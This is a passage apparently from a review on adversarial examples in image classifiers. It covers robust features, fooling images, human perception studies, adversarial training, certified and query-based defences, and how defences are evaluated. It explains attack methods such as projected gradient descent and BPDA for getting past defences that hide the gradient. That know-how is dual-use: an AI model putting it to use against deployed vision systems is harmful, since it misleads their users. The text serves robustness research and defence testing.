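Suppose the noise is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 1% of noisy versions get a wrong label. The nearest error is then about $0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$ away from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noisy versions are about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 5.54$ away, or 24 times as far. On a 0-to-255 scale, a well-aimed change of about one step per value always causes a mistake, while random noise of about 25 steps per value causes one only 1% of the time.

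Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a model labeled a panda picture "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of tries when noise moved the picture a distance of 31.4. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" version is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, found an error at 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label does not always indicate how close the nearest error is.

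For noisy pictures, a theorem about the normal distribution limits how far the typical picture can be from one that the classifier gets wrong, given the error rate. The limit holds for every classifier, linear or not, including a person. The five models that Ford and colleagues compared with this limit were close to it, so the only way to move errors much further from noisy pictures is to lower the error rate.

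It is difficult to train a network to recognize new noisy pictures. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures labelled 99.9% of them correctly in training but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise. Changes that aren't meant to fool a classifier, such as compression, can also cause errors. An Inception-v3 model trained with noise labelled 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 10% of the same pictures after compression, even though the two versions look almost identical to people.

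This explanation also fits the history of Google's service. Random noise fooled Cloud Vision in 2017, so much smaller computed changes should have been able to fool it too, and later attacks showed that they could. But the argument links two kinds of failure without explaining why classifiers make errors in noise. One network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits is also an exception. It became more robust to small changes but not to noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to its unusually non-linear behaviour.

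### Useful patterns that people do not use

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that many adversarial changes work by altering patterns that help predict the label. They call a feature $f$ useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero. A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture.

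The artificial problem contains both kinds of feature. The attack lowers the strong feature's average from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training treats both kinds alike because both reduce the number of mistakes.

To find out whether photographs contain such fragile but useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

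1. They took each training picture, such as a dog, and picked a target label, such as "cat".
2. They altered the picture very slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it "cat".
3. They recorded "cat" as its correct label, although it still looked like a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one would learn nothing useful about real cats. It learned a good deal:

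| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, each with a random label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, with the same wrong label for every picture of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest numbers but is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will learn to call every real dog a cat. A network trained on these labels could do well on real photographs only by learning the faint patterns and giving them more weight than the visible animal.

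In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the training pictures. They built new pictures that kept only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used an ordinary network's features to build the pictures instead, the classifier had almost no robustness. The training data therefore affects robustness even when the training method stays the same.

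### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to check these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, successfully repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures. Nobody reported a failed attempt.

Goh pointed out a possible flaw in the experiment. When the label is random, the small change might add a trace of an ordinary, visible feature of the target class, and the new network might learn from that feature. Goh found that this accounted for a little of the accuracy in the random version, but saw no sign of it in the version with one fixed wrong label per class.

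Nakkiran raised a broader objection by constructing adversarial images that fooled one network, but from which a new network learned nothing about real photographs. Nakkiran also made an artificial data set with no useful but fragile features, and networks trained on it could still be vulnerable. Some adversarial images are therefore "bugs" that exploit a flaw in one network rather than a real pattern in the data.

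Eric Wallace showed that a new network can also learn from other wrong labels, such as an older network's ordinary mistakes. This might mean that the new network was just copying the old one. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) answers that copying works only if the old network's labels carry useful information. For example, if the old network calls a horse on green grass a "frog", the new one can learn from that mistake that green backgrounds often go with frogs.

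The team also clarified that it meant only that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as networks use fragile features, not that adversarial images can't be bugs or that the data set is the only cause. That more modest claim has held up well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two types as distinct and says that the original theory doesn't cover the bugs.

### Confident labels for meaningless patterns

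Nguyen and colleagues produced patterns that get confident labels even though, unlike adversarial photographs, they show no recognisable object. They used an evolutionary algorithm that stored, for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, the image to which AlexNet had so far given the highest confidence. At each step, the algorithm randomly altered one of these images and replaced the stored image in any category where the altered version scored higher.

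The researchers tried two ways of representing an image. In the first, the program changed pixels individually, which produced images resembling television static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 categories reached 99% or more. In the second, a small formula set each pixel's colour from its position, which produced symmetrical, repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs.

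The regular patterns included features of the objects they were classified as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated parts usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network had apparently learned details that distinguish a baseball from the other 999 categories, without requiring a whole baseball.

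Classifiers fail partly because they must assign every image to a known category. They divide all possible images among their labels, so each label covers a huge range of images that are not photographs. A classifier estimates which label is most likely for an image, but not whether the image resembles anything in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model that also estimated how likely the image itself was could be less confident in its answer for strange patterns.

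But having to choose a label doesn't by itself explain the high confidence, because a network could give each of the 1,000 labels a probability of 0.1% when nothing fits. A label reaches 99% only when a pattern in the image raises its score far above all the others.

Nguyen and colleagues added a category for fooling patterns, with 9,000 examples, and retrained the ImageNet network. The median confidence for newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same remedy failed on handwritten digits, where new patterns still got a confidence of 99.99% after 15 rounds of retraining. The ImageNet network had also learned to detect the style of the patterns more than their lack of meaning. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, made with the same kind of formula, in the new category.

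A more recent theory tries to explain both the patterns and the altered photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the range of images that a network and a person would assign to the same concept. The network's range extends in far more independent directions than the person's. If so, an image can change in many ways that stop people from calling it a cat while the network still does, and almost any picture will be close to images that the network labels wrongly.

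Some of the patterns may mean more to people than they appear to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the machine's label, even for images that look like static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2020) found that the agreement was weak and depended on which answers the researchers offered. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for such details. People seem to have made educated guesses from superficial clues such as colour.

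### Do the same changes sway people?

Google researchers have tested whether people respond to adversarial changes in photographs. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes the first experiment, which had 38 participants. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by 200 milliseconds of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then chose between two answers, which were "cat" and "dog", "spider" and "snake", or "broccoli" and "cabbage", depending on the session.

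The researchers computed the changes using ten networks, with an added layer that imitated how the eye blurs the edges of its view. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 255, enough for people to see the changes. As a control, they flipped each computed change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped changes distorted the photographs by the same amount but hardly affected networks.

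People made more mistakes with the real changes than with the upside-down ones. Accuracy was lower in 61 of the 91 cases, where each case was one participant's results for one pair of animals or vegetables. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, the photograph might show an airplane with a change towards "dog", and the choice was between "cat" and "dog". People chose the answer that the image had been changed towards significantly more than half the time, so the changes did more than make the picture harder to see.

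People with unlimited time generally still named the right object, so MIT Technology Review (2018) was misleading when it presented the finding as *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples*.

A second paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reports the effect size for what appears to be the same experiment. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the real changes than with the control. The standardised effect, Cohen's d, was 0.66, so the difference was about two thirds of the typical spread between results. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the real changes and 8.9% with the control. The researchers warn that such large changes may simply have hidden important parts of the animals.

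Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps out of 255, and let people look for as long as they liked. In each of three experiments, almost 400 participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Sometimes the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette.

In all three experiments, people's choice of the more cat-like version matched the networks' about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even a change of 2 steps had a detectable effect (Cohen's d of about 0.2). In the most convincing experiment, the researchers altered one version towards a cat and the other towards a truck. People's choices depended on whether they were asked about a cat or a truck, so they can't just have been picking the more distorted picture.

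The effect on people is much smaller than the effect on networks. With changes of 2 steps, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. People also made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed, even with changes of 16 steps. The title of Google DeepMind's own account, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), describes the result fairly.

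These experiments support the view that adversarial changes often contain real information about the target class. If the changes worked only because of quirks in particular networks, they should not push people towards the same answer. People seem to detect the faint patterns but give them far less weight than the visible object. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest possible reasons for this, including people's richer experience of the world, their better sense of three-dimensional shape and the many feedback connections in the visual cortex.

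Comparing networks with people is not entirely fair to networks, because an attacker can calculate the gradient of a network but not of a brain. Researchers have therefore attacked people only with images made using other systems. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might be robust, or might be vulnerable to changes that nobody yet knows how to compute.

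## Which defences work, what do they cost, and how are they tested?

Training a classifier on attacked images has the best record of any defence. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, the best classifiers trained this way still label about 74% of pictures correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. Under the same attack, an ordinary classifier labels none correctly. This training takes several times as much computation and, on ImageNet, lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Some other defences guarantee that very small changes can't alter the answer, and others slow down attacks on online services. Many more looked strong only because their inventors tested them with unsuitable attacks.

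### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, $\theta$, to lower its average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each picture that the budget allows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, write this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

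The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to find weights that keep the loss low anyway. Nobody can solve either exactly for a large network, so a program alternates between them:

1. It takes a batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. It runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each picture, to raise the loss of the network as it currently stands.
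3. It calculates the loss on the altered pictures, still using the correct labels.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss, and moves on to the next batch.

The program has to make new altered pictures after each adjustment to the network, because the old ones may no longer fool it. Relying on a faint pattern that an attacker can reverse now raises the loss instead of lowering it, so the network learns to give that pattern less weight. The same pattern would have helped it classify unaltered pictures, which partly explains why its accuracy on them falls.

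Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times. They reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken pictures with a weak attack, then finishing briefly with full-size pictures and a three-step attack. In one test on ImageNet, this short finish raised accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 52.5%.

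Robust training also needs more data. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, added pictures from a diffusion model, a program that generates images, to the CIFAR-10 training set. With real pictures alone, their network correctly labelled 77.2% of unaltered test pictures and 56.9% of attacked ones. When 90% of the training pictures were generated, the figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of generated pictures, because the team trained for 1,000 rounds without stopping early, which encourages a network to memorise a small training set. Still, more data improved both accuracy and robustness, which supports the view that much of the conflict between them comes from training methods rather than the images.

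Wu and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for answers that change under attack. A setting called β controls the weight of the penalty. In their tests, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 93.1% without improving robust accuracy, which stayed close to 71%.

### The best results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of attacks. The table lists some RobustBench entries alongside results from papers.

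| Data and budget | Model | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2018 entry | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First place on RobustBench, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

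Wu and colleagues' network does not appear on the leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. They trained it for 10,000 rounds on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At their reported speed, that would take about 43 hours if each round covers 50,000 pictures, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels square.

Wang, Li and colleagues' ImageNet model has about a billion parameters and was trained on a collection of over a billion web images. Training it took about 12 times as much computation as training Swin-L, a smaller robust model. It was also fairly robust to a kind of attack not used in its training, with 70.4% accuracy when the limit applied to the total change across the picture instead of the change to each value.

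These are large improvements, but an attacker who stays within 4/255 can still make the best ImageNet model fail on 29% of photographs. The attacks on Gemini and other multimodal models in 2026 mostly used 16/255, four times that budget. Results at one budget are a poor guide to how a model would perform at a larger one, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

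Adversarial training can help against random changes too. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models, measuring both worst-case performance and the probability of a correct label after a random change within a set limit. In most comparisons, adversarial training improved both measures but reduced ordinary accuracy. Methods designed only for random changes kept more ordinary accuracy but gave less protection against attacks.

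### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered pictures, but rarely what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, made this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On ImageNet, the 30 robust models averaged 73.12% on unaltered photographs, 8.52 points below ordinarily trained models of the same designs. In 10,000 photographs, the ordinary models would make about 1,840 mistakes and the robust models about 2,690, or 46% more.

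Bunzel also compares the robust models with CoCa, the best ordinary model on record, which scores 91.0%, or 17.88 points higher. This gap overstates how much robust training lowers accuracy, because CoCa is a large image-and-text model, while many of the robust models have older or smaller designs, and 29 of the 30 had no extra training data. About 9.4 points of the gap separate CoCa from ordinary models with the same designs as the robust ones, and only the other 8.5 separate those ordinary models from the robust ones.

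The smaller figure also has a weakness, because Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published sources instead of training the models. For many ImageNet designs, he chose the original version over one with a newer, better training recipe. Where robust models benefited from newer recipes, their accuracy loss will look smaller than it is. One scores 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) avoids some of this problem because the same team trained the same networks both ways. Ordinary training gave 80.4% to 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, depending on network size, and the team put the accuracy loss from robust training at about 10%.

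The loss of accuracy on unaltered images varies with the task. Comparing only models of identical design, Bunzel found an average gap of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, though the second figure is based on only ten models. The loss has also changed over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered photographs, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

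Some designers combine an ordinary network with a robust one. One such pair, MixedNUTS, scores 95.19% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 1.5 points more than the top model on RobustBench, but its robust accuracy is 69.71%, 4 points less than that model's. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the system.

### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing is a defence that comes with a proof. In *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Talluri (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing the method in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

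Let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise and $p$ the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No change shorter than $R$ can then alter the answer, where

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. As before, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve.

The guarantee works because moving a picture by a distance $d$ moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. The old and new clouds overlap, so the winning label can't lose all its support at once. It loses support fastest if the boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the move. Even then, the label keeps a share of

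$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

This falls to one half when $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to find the nearest error of a linear classifier. Here it gives a minimum distance for any classifier, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is $0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. After a change of length 0.5, the classifier would still give the winning label to at least 91% of the noisy copies.

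A guarantee with a radius of 1.16 covers only small changes to an image. In a colour picture 224 pixels square, changing every value by 1/255 has a length of 1.52, and changing every value by 4/255 has a length of 6.1. Turning one pixel from black to white has a length of 1.73. All of these changes fall outside the guarantee, as do most stickers, rotations and shifts of the camera. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so it can apply to a label that was wrong to begin with.

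The noise makes mistakes more likely. A $\sigma$ of 0.5 is half the distance from black to white, so the classifier has to recognise objects through heavy noise. The system must also estimate $p$ from a sample. To be 99.9% sure that $p$ is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies, even if every one gets the same label. In *PuriDefense*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) consider such repeated classification too computationally demanding for a large online service, which may handle millions of pictures a day.

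Proofs also exist for attacks that can change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit. RobustBench lists a small CIFAR-10 network proven to label 32.24% of pictures correctly whatever an attacker does within a limit of 8/255. Its accuracy under the standard attacks was 32.64%, almost the same as the proven figure. But its accuracy on unaltered pictures is only 44.73%, about half that of an ordinary network.

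### Slowing attacks on online services

An online service can limit how often a customer queries it, which the owner of a downloadable model cannot do. A limit of 100 similar pictures per customer would seriously hinder attacks that can need thousands of queries per picture, such as SimBA and Brunner and colleagues' method. It would do nothing against Cai and colleagues' attack, which needs about three queries, or against the 2026 attacks that rely entirely on open encoders.

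Such limits are also awkward to enforce. An attacker can open several accounts, and an honest customer may send many similar pictures, such as frames from a video. The service can also withhold scores, which makes each answer less informative, but customers may want the scores.

Another approach makes the system's answers less useful for estimating a gradient. Guo, Li and colleagues first tried a purifier, a small network meant to remove adversarial changes before the classifier receives the picture. When the purifier treated every picture the same way, a strong query-based attack left the system with only 5.1% robust accuracy on ImageNet. A fixed purifier is part of the system the attacker queries, so an attack based on the final answers already takes it into account.

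They then divided each picture into patches and chose a purifier for each patch at random from a pool. Suppose an attacker tests a small change that raises the target label's score by 0.006, but a different choice of purifiers typically moves the score by 0.02. The attacker can't reliably tell from a single answer whether the change helped. Averaging repeated answers would help, but reducing the random variation from 0.02 to 0.002 takes about 100 queries instead of one.

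Randomness therefore slows this kind of attack but does not rule it out, and it works best with a query limit. Because each patch goes through only one purifier, the method takes about as much computation as a single purifier. It does not stop an attacker from making a manipulated image on a surrogate model and sending it once.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Some defences make a gradient attack fail without making the classifier more robust. In the earlier three-label example, the raw scores were 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for teapot. If the designer multiplies every score by 100, the order of the labels stays the same for every picture, so every adversarial image still fools the classifier. But the confidence in "dog" is now about $e^{-200}$, which is too small for a standard 32-bit number. The computer therefore records a confidence of exactly 100% for "cat", a loss of 0 and a gradient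 of 0. An attack that follows the gradient leaves the picture unchanged, and the defence appears perfect.

Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Athalye, who had led the work on the plastic turtle, examined the problem with Carlini and Wagner in 2018. According to Talluri, they broke seven defences from a single machine-learning conference that year.

Their methods show why such defences are weak. A defence might round every colour value to one of 16 levels before classification. Raising a value from 120 to 121 then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence to get the answer but calculates the gradient as if rounding had left the values unchanged. The resulting gradient is approximate, but usually good enough. If a defence uses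 random changes instead, the attacker averages the gradient over many of them, as the turtle's makers averaged over viewpoints.

An attack that takes many small steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single step, and an attacker with full access to the model should succeed at least as often as one without it. If there is no limit on how much the image can change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with a different one. If a test contradicts any of these expectations, the attack was probably faulty, and its low success rate is not evidence of robustness.

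### A standard attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, recommends how to test defences. It describes robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance, since an attacker can often make a classifier with superhuman accuracy do no better than random guessing. Its checklist, as summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes using several different attacks, checking that each has run long enough, and designing attacks for the particular defence.

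AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, automates the first two of these recommendations. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody can make a defence look better by choosing poor ones:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The second is a targeted version with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
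- A third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another label.
- Square Attack changes random square areas of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses scores but no gradients.

A picture counts as correctly labelled only if it survives all four. The second attack's loss deals with the trick of multiplying the scores. In its basic, untargeted form, it is

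$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the result is $-(5-3)/(5-1) = -0.5$. For 500, 300 and 100, it is still $-0.5$, so the attack has a gradient to follow. Square Attack is a further check because hiding gradients alone can't defeat it.

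Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. On RobustBench, four published defences have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, though each labels at least 89% of unaltered pictures correctly. AutoAttack is much less useful for comparing ordinary models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used weaker attacks because AutoAttack reduced almost all such models to below 10% accuracy.

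RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard and publishes many of the models so that others can attack them. To enter, a model must generally have non-zero gradients, its answers must not depend on chance, and it must not run its own search while classifying a picture. The rules exist because, according to RobustBench, defences that break them often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with concrete proofs. The rules make comparisons fairer, but they prevent the leaderboard from judging randomised defences like the one Guo, Li and colleagues proposed.

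### Why testers still adapt their attacks

A fixed attack becomes easier to resist once it is known, because designers may tune their defences to it, even unintentionally. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which testers design for a specific defence, and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

| Defence | Data | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
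|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained robust network. Under AutoAttack, it appears to raise the accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers used BPDA to get a better gradient through the added operation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. Bunzel still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the higher figure. RobustBench records a similar fall on CIFAR-100. Testers attacked Stable Neural ODE with adversarial images made on the robust network it was built from.

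For most other entries, the two figures are the same or almost the same. That is reassuring only if somebody has tried hard to beat AutoAttack on that entry, and the leaderboard doesn't show how often that has happened.

Talluri describes a larger failure among defences that use a diffusion model to clean each picture. Cleaning takes many random steps. Earlier tests calculated the gradient through these steps incorrectly and tried too few random runs. With correct gradients and enough runs, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned versions. The input filters that researchers tried on multimodal models in 2026 still need this kind of test.

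Talluri, citing a 2025 paper, reports that even TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. Adversarial training has held up under more scrutiny than any other method here, but each new model trained this way still needs to be tested.

### Testing larger models

Strong attacks are slow because each adversarial image takes dozens of passes through the network. Researchers save time by testing fewer pictures or leaving out part of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures, left out AutoAttack's FAB attack, and got robust accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. A small, consistent error like this hardly affects comparisons within one paper, but it could change which of two models from different papers ranks higher.

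Small samples are a bigger problem on ImageNet. The robust Swin-L model in the table above scored 59.6% under attack on 5,000 photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for what appears to be the same model on 1,000 random photographs, and 79.7% on the unaltered versions. Chance can explain the difference between the two scores under attack, since the margin of error for 1,000 photographs is about ±3 points. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports gaps between small-scale results and those from attacks on robust ImageNet models using a million pictures.

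Many large models run with 16-bit numbers to save memory, but this can also weaken a test. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) found that attacks on vision-language models were significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers, presumably because 16-bit rounding destroys small differences that the attack needs. A real attacker with a copy of the model can use whichever precision works better, so the tester should too.

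Adversarial training extends to the image encoders in multimodal models. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an open multimodal model, fails almost completely under attacks at 8/255 with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but keeps some ability to describe pictures and answer questions with an encoder trained on attacked images. Retraining an encoder takes fairly little compute compared with building a whole multimodal model. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports training times of about ten hours on one data-centre graphics card for a smaller version of CLIP, and six days on four cards for a larger one.

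Deciding what a robust multimodal model should do is harder, because many different descriptions of a photograph can be correct. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that attacks on large language models pose problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than attacks on classifiers. It adds that progress was slow even against small changes to images. That seems harsh given the rise from 44% to about 75% on CIFAR-10, but the point about definitions is sound, since the 2026 results changed with the similarity threshold.

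### Robust models and human judgement

A model that resists small changes might be expected to sort pictures into categories more as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They looked for images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. An image generator produced blends of two categories, such as a golden retriever and a lion, and a search program adjusted its input to minimise

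$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

This is low only when the first classifier is confident that image $x$ shows category $A$ and the second is confident that it shows category $B$. The team made 1,008 such images, using all six pairs of classifiers and eight categories. Sixty people each judged 168 of them by choosing between the two categories, so every image got ten judgements.

On images designed to make it disagree with another model, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The majority choice of the other nine people who saw an image matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not hopelessly ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

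Part of this result follows from how the team selected the images. If one classifier labels an image "lion" and the other labels it "golden retriever", a person choosing between the two labels must agree with exactly one classifier. The average for each pair is therefore always 50%, and so is the average of the four published figures. The figures do show, however, that no classifier stood out. If one had matched human judgement closely, people would usually have chosen its label, and the other classifiers would have scored well below 50%. In the team's simulations, such a classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

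The team ran more than 2,600 searches and kept the images that divided the classifiers most. The figures therefore show which classifiers are right more often on those images, but not how often robust classifiers make mistakes in everyday use. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same four classifiers chose the correct label from 1,000 options between 71.0% and 79.7% of the time.

Agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0% when the team tested each classifier on images made to divide the other models. Seventeen robust models not used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were still selected, so the 14-point gap doesn't measure the difference on everyday images either, but it can't result from targeting those 17 models.

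Reznik and colleagues point out that these results do not contradict the case for adversarial training, which is meant to protect only against small changes to natural photographs. The generated images fall outside that range, so the training does not directly teach a model how to label them. Among the 17 further models, greater robustness was not associated with closer agreement with people, although a sample that small could miss a modest relationship.
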